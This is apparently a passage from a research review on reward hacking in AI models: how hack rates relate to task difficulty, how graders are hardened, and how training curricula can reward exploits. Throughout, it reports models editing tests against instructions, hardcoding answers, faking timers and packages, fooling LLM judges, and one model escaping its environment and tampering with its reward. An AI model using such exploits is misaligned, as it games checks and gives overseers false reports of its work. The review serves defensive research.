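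Ambiguity could also explain some of the results on impossible coding tasks. GPT-5 and o3 were told to pass all the tests, but the tests contradicted the specification, so the models could not follow both instructions. Another task asked for a fix to stop database code from using outdated option names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 complied with the test and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse.

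Claude models did most of their cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks by editing tests after the prompt had told them in capital letters not to. A misunderstanding is much less plausible in those cases, so ambiguity cannot explain most of the hacks.

The chess results show that the hack rate can change even when difficulty doesn't. Astra could not win honestly in any version of the test, and the engine was equally useful in all of them, yet engine use ranged from every game to none. A study that finds less hacking on its hardest tasks therefore has to rule out the possibility that those tasks also had clearer rules.

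### A task with nothing to learn

*BAITBENCH*, the set of data tasks with planted shortcuts, appears to show that agents hack less when a task is hopeless. Prasad and colleagues' judges counted 16.3% of runs as hacks on the task with random labels, which has no honest solution. They counted 72.5% on the task with near-copies and 82.5% on the task with shared sources, both of which have an honest solution.

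However, the shortcuts are not equally available. In the two solvable tasks, the agent can find a shortcut in the training data, which it may use freely. When the labels are random, the training data doesn't help predict the test labels. To score well above 50%, the agent must either use the test labels, which the instructions explicitly forbid except for scoring, or try many models until one does well by luck, which gains very little on a large test set.

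The judging rules also lowered the measured hacking rate on this task. Agents often read the test labels and used them to compare candidate models. The rules did not count this as hacking if the final program did not exploit the labels and scored close to chance on the hidden test. One judge flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other 21.0%, so the low rate is uncertain.

Both judges flagged 41 runs, citing the agent's sequence of actions rather than visible code in the final program. This suggests that none of these agents wrote the test labels into its program, although that would have given a perfect score for very little work. The agents may have been respecting the ban rather than giving up on a hopeless task.

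The agents also had no pass mark to reach, so scoring 50% was not like failing a test. An honest agent could submit a simple model and report that it had found no pattern. To compare hopeless and solvable tasks fairly, the researchers would have to plant the same shortcut in both, for example by adding near-copies with matching labels to the task with random labels.

### Searches for answers that are not there

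Gui's study of bug fixing in large open-source projects is closer to ordinary work. It used 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Eight models attempted each task three times, for a total of 480 runs. Gui recorded three increasingly serious kinds of search: looking for later versions in the project's history, digging through its raw storage for deleted versions, and scanning the rest of the computer.

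In one run, a DeepSeek model had to fix a timing bug in Linux. It reasoned that benchmark builders often copy an earlier version of a project and that the published fix might still be in the files. It searched the history, the raw storage, the network and the disk, found nothing, and went back to its own plan for the fix. Gui's count includes this run because it covers all attempts, not only successful hacks.

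More models tended to search on tasks where rewards varied more between attempts. Gui treats higher variation as a sign of a harder task. Two of the eight models searched on a task whose reward had a standard deviation of 0.698, and seven searched on the task with the highest standard deviation, 1.025. No model searched on either of two low-variation tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label.

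A pass-or-fail reward varies most at a 50% success rate, so low variation can mean that a task is either very easy or far too hard.

The published figures do not show which it is. They exceed what a reward of 0 or 1 can produce, so the reward scale must be wider. If a pass earned 1 and a failure −1, for example, the email task's standard deviation of 0.642 would mean a success rate of about 88% or 12%. The correction is simple, so 88% is far more likely, and the file-type task was probably easy too.

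The pattern therefore fits both a continued rise in hacking and a hump, since both shapes rise at first. It cannot show whether hacking eventually falls, because Gui selected tasks that models sometimes solve. Ranking tasks by variation could not show this anyway, since it would place hopeless tasks next to trivial ones.

Not every model searches, even when a task is near the edge of its ability. When Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 separately on the same 20 tasks, the model made none of these searches, apart from queries about installed software on a build problem, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

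### Which shape fits better

The evidence slightly favours the view that hacking rises with difficulty, peaks, and then falls slowly, remaining common on tasks far out of reach. Models still hack often on tasks with no honest solution, so hacking is not confined to tasks just out of reach. But among the impossible SWE-bench tasks, successful cheating fell as the original tasks got harder, probably because cheating also took more work.

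The evidence that hacking falls on tasks far out of reach is weak because it comes mainly from that one comparison, which averages over models that cheat in different ways. Hacking is still likely to level off wherever the exploit takes the same effort on every task, as with a leaked answer or a chess engine. No experiment here tests the same models with the same exploit on easy tasks, tasks at the edge of their ability, and hopeless tasks.

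## How exploits get cheaper for stronger models and dearer through better graders

To exploit a grader, a model has to notice a flaw, build something that uses it, and get the result past any other checks on the work. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of its chances at each stage. With a 50% chance at each, an attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time. With an 80% chance at each, it succeeds 51% of the time, about four times as often. A moderate improvement in each skill can therefore greatly reduce the effort a successful exploit takes.

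### Noticing a flaw

Showing a model the grader's code removes most of the work of noticing a flaw. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tried this on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench. They told three models to get full marks without doing the task, and counted the share of attempts that succeeded as hacks:

| Model | Code hidden | Code visible | Hidden ÷ visible |
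|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 83.3% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 99.3% | 0.70 |

If the code only helped the models notice a usable flaw, the last column would be the chance that each model notices one unaided. This reading is rough because the code also helps a model build its exploit. Even so, these models seem to differ more in noticing flaws than in using them.

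A model can also have less to notice on its own if it is given descriptions of known exploits. When Zeng and colleagues gave the models publicly documented tricks, the success rate of Opus 5 rose from 69.9% to 95.4% and that of Sol from 43.5% to 88.2%, while Gemini's stayed at 23.2%. Training data can have the same effect. The model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* describes a small model whose training included 2,973 documents explaining the exploits in a test environment called djinn. Ordinary training data may also teach models about exploits by accident, since people publish a lot about reward hacking.

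Roth and colleagues varied how hard an exploit was to find by hiding the answer to a game of Wordle in a file at six levels of difficulty. They ran each of five models 30 times per level. At the lowest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next, the model had to list the contents of its own folder. They then placed the file deeper in the file system, among more and more decoys, and at the highest level they also encrypted it and put the key in a separate folder.

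The hack rate fell as the file became harder to reach. For two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, it fell from 100% to zero once the prompt no longer gave the file's location. Finding the file then took a single command, so the extra effort can hardly explain the drop. Those models may not have searched for the file at all, or they may have taken the prompt's mention of it as permission to open it.

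### Building the exploit

A model that notices a flaw may still fail to benefit from it. In Roth and colleagues' games, reading a hidden solution reliably raised the win rate, but triggering a planted bug helped in some games and made no consistent difference in others.

EleutherAI built djinn to study a wider range of exploits. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty grader. The easiest exploit is to put a particular phrase in a comment. In one of the harder ones, the grader computes the expected answers from the same inputs it gave the submitted program, so the program can replace those inputs with ones it already has answers for.

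EleutherAI trained four models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. The smallest, Qwen 3 4B, missed many types. When it tried to solve problems properly, it also tended to write code that failed on unusual inputs, which gave it a high pass rate on graders with too few tests. A weak model can therefore appear to exploit a grader when it has only made a mistake that the grader didn't catch.

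Two of the larger models, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%. Their similar success when asked suggests that the exploits were about equally hard for both to build. Qwen may have used them less often because it was less inclined to, or because it only looked for them when instructed.

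Training on exploits mostly made the models more reliable at the types of exploit they could already find. There were exceptions, such as replacing real functionality with a mock version, which both models managed only after training.

### Getting past the check

Wrong answers from stronger models are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones stayed consistent with their early mistakes. These were honest mistakes by models that are now old, but invented results probably also become more convincing as models get stronger.

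A model can also pass by confusing the judge. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to fill its answers with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model judging the answers, which then accepted wrong ones. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the answers' style, so an easy addition to a grader can sometimes make an exploit useless.

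Reading a model's reasoning can also catch hacks, but it would miss the 28% of exploit episodes in which Thaman found no stated rationale.

### Exploits that work on every task

The grader's checks determine whether an exploit gets harder along with the task. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics processors, uses the same grading code for every task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in KernelBench's timer. A submission can replace the timing function with one that always returns zero, which makes any program look infinitely fast.

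A model can also spread the effort of finding a flaw like this over many tasks. If finding the flaw takes 200 tool calls and each use takes two, the exploit takes 202 calls on a single task but averages four per task over 100 tasks. To benefit, the model has to carry the exploit from one task to the next, either in its context or through training.

Making up results can take just as little effort if the grader checks only their format, as with the invented pipeline metrics in Thaman's benchmark. But if the grader recomputes the metrics on hidden data, the invented numbers have to be nearly right. Getting them that close may take much of the work the model was avoiding, and more of it on a harder task.

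Other exploits take more work as the number of tests grows. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build whole systems, from small file parsers to operating system kernels. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a table instead of translating programs. Such a table grows with the number of tests, so faking a compiler for a much more complicated language would take no more work if the number of tests stayed the same.

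### Making exploits harder

Thaman tried four ways of hardening the Reward Hacking Benchmark, separately and together:

| Change to the environment | Hack rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Randomise file names, or add codes that must carry through the steps | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Verify each step, for example by recomputing it | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Remove files that the task does not need | 4.1% | 36.9% |
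| Protect the grading files and reject badly formed output | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

The success rate was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after all four changes, so hardening did not make the tasks noticeably more difficult to solve.

If each change removed the same share of hacks whether or not the others were in place, the four together would leave a hack rate of 1.3%. The actual rate was lower, possibly because models switch exploits. If a model that can't read the answer file fakes a step instead, removing the file alone prevents few hacks, but also verifying the steps blocks both exploits.

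Many tasks offer several ways to cheat. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 terminal tasks and found exploits in 16% of them. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process under the right name, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

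Zhong and colleagues set up a loop of three agents to close such gaps automatically. One attacks the grader, another patches it, and the third tries the task honestly to confirm that real solutions still pass. Gemini 3 Flash played all three roles on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. Afterwards, attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%.

The patches also blocked some real solutions. The share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. On a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the patched grader rejected some legitimate changes to the formula being optimised. But the patches hindered exploits much more than real solutions. The average number of attempts per successful exploit rose from 2.6 to 6.0, while the number per accepted solution rose from 1.3 to 1.5.

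On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the honest agent with a single reference solution. The patched grader they examined stopped every attack in their test set, but it also rejected every honest attempt by the two models they tested. After another patch relaxed two of the defences, the grader accepted over 90% of honest attempts and still stopped the attacks.

Zeng and colleagues developed the loop further. They first moved the grader to a separate environment that receives only the model's output. A small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then patched the graders for up to 15 rounds. These are the success rates of attacks by Claude Opus 5:

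| Stage | Code hidden | Code visible |
|---|---|---|
| Original graders | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% |

With the code hidden, the first two rounds lowered the success rate by 12 points, and the last ten lowered it by one. Opus 5 still solved 91.2% of the tasks honestly, down from 93.1% at the start. The success rates were higher with the code visible, which means that much of the protection comes from flaws being hard to notice and would be lost if the grader's code leaked.

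Thaman also expects diminishing returns, but because models will improve. As they do, graders that test their abilities may have to become more complex, and the models may find subtler exploits. Developers would then have to keep updating the graders to hold the hack rate down. Luna's success against the stronger Opus 5 gives some reason for optimism, since it suggests that developers can prepare graders for models they do not yet have.

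### Weaker graders on harder tasks

Tasks that are hard to solve can also be hard to check. In a large program, many faults appear only when features interact. Ten features form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, so a grader that tests each feature separately covers a smaller share of the possible faults as the program grows.

Zhao and colleagues measured this with tests of individual features, which the agents could see, and hidden tests that combined the same features. The reference programs for the longest tasks were about nine times as long as those for the shortest (45,600 lines against 5,100), but the average number of visible tests was almost the same (54 against 53).

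The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. The 90th percentile of this gap, where the worst tenth of runs begins, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. The relationship was loose, with an R² of 0.21.

The measure also counts honest failures, such as when an agent tries but fails to make a program's parts work together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, perhaps because they build better programs. The results therefore suggest that visible tests miss more on larger tasks, but they are weaker evidence that agents exploit the tests more often on those tasks.

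Language models that act as judges have a different weakness on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected correct answers to these problems more often, partly because they worked out their own answer for comparison and got it wrong. The study found no clear link between a problem's difficulty and how often judges caught wrong answers. Because some correct work earns nothing, a model must do more genuine work for the same reward, while exploits get no easier. A stronger judge helped little on the hardest problems.

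A task can also be impossible to check for reasons unrelated to difficulty. In one Terminal Bench task, the model must overwrite files several times before deleting them, which leaves the same visible result as ordinary deletion. Some very hard problems are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, which anyone can verify by multiplication. Graders will therefore probably weaken near the edge of a model's ability only on certain kinds of task, such as building large systems.

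### Which cost falls faster

OpenAI (2026) reported in July that its models had spent "a substantial amount of inference compute" on the way to obtaining a benchmark's solutions from the AI company Hugging Face. This is a case of an exploit that needs a lot of compute becoming feasible.

Whether better models will use such exploits more often depends on whether the exploit cost falls faster than the solution cost, but researchers have rarely measured both on the same tasks. Zeng and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, using the average number of attempts per success:

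| Model | Per real solution | Per exploit, original graders | Per exploit, hardened graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2 | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 8.3 |

Opus 5 needed 13% fewer attempts per solution than Gemini. It needed 67% fewer attempts per exploit on the original graders and 32% fewer on the hardened ones. Sol solved more of the tasks than Gemini but had no advantage in exploiting the hardened graders.

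By this measure, the exploit cost fell faster than the solution cost between Gemini and Opus 5. But the models come from different companies, and an attempt at an exploit may be longer or shorter than an attempt at a solution. Zeng and colleagues also selected tasks that the weaker Luna could already solve, which left the solution cost little room to fall. On tasks near the limit of a model's ability, a similar gain in capability might cut the solution cost from 50 attempts to five, a larger drop than even the threefold fall in exploit cost on the original graders.

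## What happens when training keeps moving to harder tasks

As a model improves, developers replace the tasks it has mastered with ones near the limit of its ability. If models cheat when an exploit is easier than a real solution, hacking should be most common on these tasks. Whether hacking declines during training therefore depends on how developers choose the new tasks and what they do with tasks the model passes by cheating.

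### Why mastered tasks stop being useful

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance that a group of *G* attempts with pass rate *s* all get the same score, in which case the model learns nothing from them:

*s*ᴳ + (1 − *s*)ᴳ

When training compares 16 attempts at the same task, the chance that all of them get the same result is 85% at a pass rate of 1% or 99%, 19% at 10% or 90%, and almost zero at 50%. The model learns nothing from a group with identical results, so most of the computing time spent on very easy or very hard tasks is wasted. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run that spent 156 steps on a task far too hard for the model while the reward stayed flat. It recommends starting with tasks that some attempts pass and others fail, then raising the difficulty as the model improves.

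Harder tasks may also teach the model more. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) measures the difficulty of reasoning problems by how many operations they take. On problems with two to ten operations, which earlier training had covered, reinforcement learning made models more likely to succeed on a single attempt but no more likely to succeed at least once in 128 attempts. On longer problems, models became more likely to succeed at least once in 128 attempts if they had trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what they already knew.

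### How developers keep tasks near the edge

The simplest method is to measure solve rates before training and discard tasks outside a chosen range. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes a filter that kept a task only if its pass rate was above zero and below 80% at every size of the task, which left 215 of 250 tasks. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues describe training the model of that name. They had a small Qwen model try each mathematics, code, science and logic problem eight or 16 times, and removed those that proved too easy.

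A filter applied once goes out of date as the model learns. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of tasks with a perfect pass rate kept growing during training, and introduces dynamic sampling to deal with this. The training system draws more tasks than it needs, makes a group of attempts at each, and discards the groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. It repeats this until the remaining groups fill a batch.

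INTELLECT-3's training combined a filter of this kind with easy, normal and hard pools of problems. The system assigned each problem to a pool by its observed solve rate and controlled how many it drew from each pool at every step.

Selection alone can't help once the model has mastered the whole collection, so some methods generate new tasks during training. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, turned programming problems into 2,739 generators, each of which can produce endless versions of one problem at adjustable difficulty, for example with a longer list of numbers. After each step, the system updates the difficulty:

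new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (pass rate − target pass rate)

β sets the speed of adjustment. With β = 2 and a target of 50%, a pass rate of 75% would raise the difficulty by half a level.

Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, made small random changes to the settings of such generators and concentrated training on the settings that gave mixed results. On problems about dice probabilities, their model reached 71.8% accuracy after 500 steps. The best comparison method, which chose from a fixed set of difficulty levels, reached 33.3%.

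Large training runs also move to harder tasks. The AI company Reflection trained its open model Beam on over 100 million attempts, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company added a harder set of software tasks when the run was 83% complete.

### How a filter treats exploits

These methods measure how often attempts pass, and an undetected exploit counts as a pass. If a model can't solve a task but exploits the grader in one of 16 attempts, the task has a pass rate of 6.25% and looks hard but learnable. ProgAgent's range would include the task, and dynamic sampling would keep its group of attempts.

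A filter can raise the share of exploitable tasks. Suppose 1,000 tasks are beyond a model's ability, and 100 of them have an exploit that the model uses in 5% of its attempts. With 16 attempts per task, dynamic sampling discards all 900 tasks without an exploit, because every attempt fails. It keeps about 56 of the other 100, since the chance of at least one exploit in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Filtering therefore raises the exploitable share of these unsolvable tasks from 10% to 100%.

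At the other extreme, if the model exploits a task on every attempt, the filter discards the task as too easy. By then the model has already learned the exploit and may have carried it over to other tasks.

Methods that help a model learn more from hard tasks can also help it learn more from exploits. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for favouring a narrow band of medium difficulty, because when the number of attempts is fixed, all of them usually fail on a hard task. It proposes making more attempts at harder tasks. But if the model exploits a task in 1% of attempts, increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 64 raises the chance of at least one exploit from 15% to 47%.

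Faro and colleagues give each problem a priority score. A problem with no successes scores zero, and any other problem scores 1 minus its success rate. With 16 attempts, a single exploit on an impossible problem would raise its score from zero to 0.94, the highest possible. The system averages these scores over recent problems with the same settings, so one exploit would barely change the average. But if the model used an exploit in 5% of its attempts at every impossible problem of a given type, the average would be 0.51, about the same as for a type it genuinely solves half the time.

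Their version of GRPO also divides by the average distance from the mean reward instead of the standard deviation, so that problems with only one success don't lose influence. This raises the weight of a single success among 16 attempts from 3.9 to 8, whether that success is genuine or hacked.

Pass rates on real tasks are consistent with this concern. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and called a task hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the official fix. Across 134 publicly submitted systems, pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks than on other tasks with the same human difficulty rating. Most of this gap disappeared when Rajan compared hackable tasks only with others the attacker could pass, which suggests that the hackable tasks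 were also easier to solve.

Rajan also examined the data used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers had kept only solutions that passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these solutions alongside the official fixes, and a language model judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong. One of the wrong solutions checked for the random seeds used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table.

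### When hacked successes raise the difficulty

A curriculum that responds to the pass rate can push the difficulty beyond what the model can really do. Suppose a model solves a share *p* of its attempts and, when it would otherwise fail, exploits the grader with chance *h*. Its pass rate is

*p* + *h*(1 − *p*)

If a rule like the one in SCALER aims for a pass rate of 50%, the difficulty settles where this expression equals 0.5:

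| Chance of an exploit when stuck (*h*) | Genuine successes | Hacked successes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% |

If *h* is 50% or more, the pass rate stays above the target even when the model solves almost nothing, so the system keeps raising the difficulty until it reaches the maximum.

If the model becomes more capable but *h* stays at 20%, the system gives it harder tasks until it again solves 37.5% of them and hacks another 12.5%. The hack rate in training doesn't decline, even if the model now solves every task it used to hack. If training raises *h* from 20% to 40%, hacking nearly triples while the pass rate stays at 50%, so a developer watching only the pass rate wouldn't notice the increase.

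This calculation assumes that exploits work equally well at every difficulty. If they get harder along with the tasks, *h* falls as the difficulty rises, and the difficulty settles sooner. SCALER's problems leave few opportunities to cheat because each has a single correct answer, which a program computes. The risk is greater for agents that can edit files or search for answers. SCALER also temporarily retires a generator that stays at its maximum difficulty for five steps, which would limit a runaway curriculum.

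### Training from easy to hard

Deng and colleagues tested how the order of tasks affects hacking. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Their data cover 325 training runs with 33 combinations of settings such as problem order, learning rate and attempts per problem.

Most of the runs used the loophole from *Steering RL Training*, in which a model can write its own run_tests() function. The other 20 runs used a second loophole. The prompt asked for the shortest possible code and showed example tests, and the model could get full reward by hardcoding the answers to those examples.

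Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half the attempts are hacks. The hack rate before training predicted onset poorly. A model that hacked more at the start could take much longer to reach onset than one that hacked less, and even runs with the same recipe differed considerably. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five others, the average error was 24%.

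Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, did better. For each problem, it tracks the chances of a correct solution, a hack and any other result. It learns from a few completed runs how a reward for one attempt changes these chances on all the problems. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the results of eight recipes for the larger one, with an average error of 11%.

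They then compared eight ways of ordering the problems. Four were simple baselines: random order, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. They measured easiness and hackability by how the model behaved before training. They had designed the other four to delay hacking and had chosen them using the simulator's predictions.

Hacking began earlier with the easiest-first ordering than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that this ordering leaves the hard problems for later, when the model has already discovered an exploit and genuine solutions are too rare to compete with it. This fits the earlier equation, in which the more common of two successful behaviours pulls ahead. Comparing hack rates on easy and hard problems within these runs would test this explanation.

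With task orderings chosen using SimHack, training ran nearly twice as long (96.6% longer on average) before half the attempts were hacks. The rate of correct, unhacked solutions before that point was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. The baselines include easiest first and most hackable first, so the advantage over a random order may be smaller. The orderings delayed the point at which half the attempts were hacks, but hacking can become common well before then.

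The task order in these experiments was fixed in advance rather than adjusted to the model's pass rate. The experiments show that an easy-to-hard order can make hacking worse, but they do not test whether hacked successes cause an adaptive curriculum to advance to tasks beyond the model's ability.

### When loopholes appear faster than repairs

Harder training tasks would matter less if developers could fix every loophole before the model found it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was creating training environments faster than its systems could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and reward hacks and configuration errors "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them."

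In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt its systems for running and reviewing them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, and reinstated them only after repairs. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

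This account supports the claim that repair can fall behind, but the backlog it describes is due to the number of new environments and the need for human review, not the difficulty of the tasks. In a later investigation of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

Anthropic also tested what happens if hackable environments stay in training, using 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model trained on them broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

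### Removing tasks that models hack

Developers can keep hacking from increasing as tasks get harder by removing the tasks that models hack. Reflection did this at several stages for Beam. Before training, an agent with a list of known reward hacks tried to get full marks on command-line tasks without solving them, and Reflection discarded every task the agent hacked. When new hacks appeared during training, Reflection removed the affected tasks too. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the pool of tasks shrank over time as a result.

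For software tasks, another model examined each solution that passed the tests, and any solution it judged to be a hack received no reward. This also corrects the pass rate that the filter uses to measure difficulty. If a model can pass a task only by hacking, and the judge catches every hack, the pass rate returns to zero and the filter discards the task as too hard.

Discarding most of a task collection doesn't necessarily harm training. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) found at least one flaw, such as a weak grader or mismatched instructions, in more than 60% of the environments in TMax, a public collection. When they trained models on fewer than 30% of the environments, the improvements from reinforcement learning were larger by an average of 106% on one benchmark and 30% on another. Their method also penalised agents for repeating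 themselves, so filtering may not account for all of the gain.

A developer can also look for signs that a curriculum is advancing because of hacked successes. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to design web pages, with other models judging the results. They adapted SCALER's difficulty rule and added a second score from human experts or a judge not used in training. If the training reward in an environment rises while the second score stays flat or falls, the system removes the environment until a person has reviewed it. This check could still miss a model that improves on some tasks while hacking others, because both scores would rise.

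The number of hackable tasks a search finds also depends on how capable the attacking model is. In Rajan's audit, Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked an average of 57.8%. A developer who checks tasks with today's model may therefore miss exploits that a later model, or the same model after more training, will find. Repairs also need checking, because 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the official fix. Rajan ran each new test on both the official fix and the wrong solution, and kept only the tests that accepted the first and rejected the second. This produced working repairs for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in the coding agent's training data.

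SimHack helps reviewers decide which tasks to check first by estimating how strongly a hack on one problem encourages hacking on others. This is different from how often the model hacks that problem. In one of the highest-ranked examples, a program that was supposed to count the ways to colour a grid instead returned a fixed answer for each grid size, such as 580,986 for a five-by-five grid.

Filtering is harder for the developers of the strongest models. Yao and colleagues trained models of up to 27 billion parameters and could use OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4 to check that a task had a solution. Reflection similarly discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed repeatedly, and checked the successful attempts for hacks. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to check tasks with. If every honest attempt at a task fails, the developer needs a trusted reference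 solution or a human expert to tell whether the task is hard or can only be passed by cheating.

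## Why models with the same ability hack at different rates

If effort alone decided whether a model hacks, two models that are equally good at a set of tasks should hack on them about equally often. In Thaman's benchmark, some pairs of models with similar success rates hacked at very different rates:

| Model | Success rate | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
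| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |

The success rates include runs in which the model hacked, so o3's rate may overstate its ability. If every one of its hacks turned a failure into a success, o3's genuine success rate would be about 76%, the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hacked in 0.8% of runs. Even on this assumption, o3 hacked about fifteen times as often as a model of equal ability.

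Roth and colleagues found a similar gap in games with a hidden answer file. When they did not hack, o3 won 74% of its games and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 73%. But o3 hacked in 29.1% of its runs and Sonnet in 1.8%.

Two models can be equally good at a task without being equally good at finding exploits. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, largely removed this difference by making both the tasks and the exploits trivial. They gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, such as converting Roman numerals. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the task description. Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the description and not to edit the tests, but also that a task would be accepted only when all its tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts:

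| Model | Cheated | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

No model could pass honestly, and presumably every model could write a line that returned the wrong answer for one input. Differences in effort can therefore hardly explain cheating rates that run from 0% to 100%. Models also recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the attempts in which they cheated, so they rarely cheated because they had overlooked it.

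But the models may have interpreted the instructions differently. When Ozer and Nti added that the description took priority over the tests and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. The addition settled which instruction came first, and it also gave the models an acceptable way to finish without passing the tests. Some of the original gap may therefore reflect how each model resolved an unclear instruction, rather than its willingness to break a clear one.

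The most likely source of these differences is post-training, all the training a developer does after a model has learned to predict text. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero learned only through reinforcement learning. Because all of their post-training differs, we can't tell from this comparison which part of it matters. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 come from different companies and have even less in common.

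### Habits from training

A model may learn an exploit on tasks where it works and then keep using it elsewhere. In the study where models searched for published fixes, all of them had the same tools and instructions, but they differed in how often they searched and how far they went. Gui believes they learned to search in training environments that leaked the answer, and kept searching when there was nothing to find. This is an inference, which can't be confirmed without access to the companies' training environments.

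Experiments that control the training give more direct support. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a forum post, reports that models trained on fairly harmless hacks also used hacks that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to tamper with a number game later hardcoded answers to programming problems.

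Training can change how readily a model hacks without giving it practice at exploits. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack but contain no demonstrations of it. This could make reward hacking more or less common, although the tasks and the effort needed to exploit or solve them stayed the same.

Hacking also repeats within a single run. In Roth and colleagues' series of Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. The model's weights do not change between games, so this differs from a habit learned in training. The model may repeat the hack only because it has already found the answer file and no longer has to search for it.

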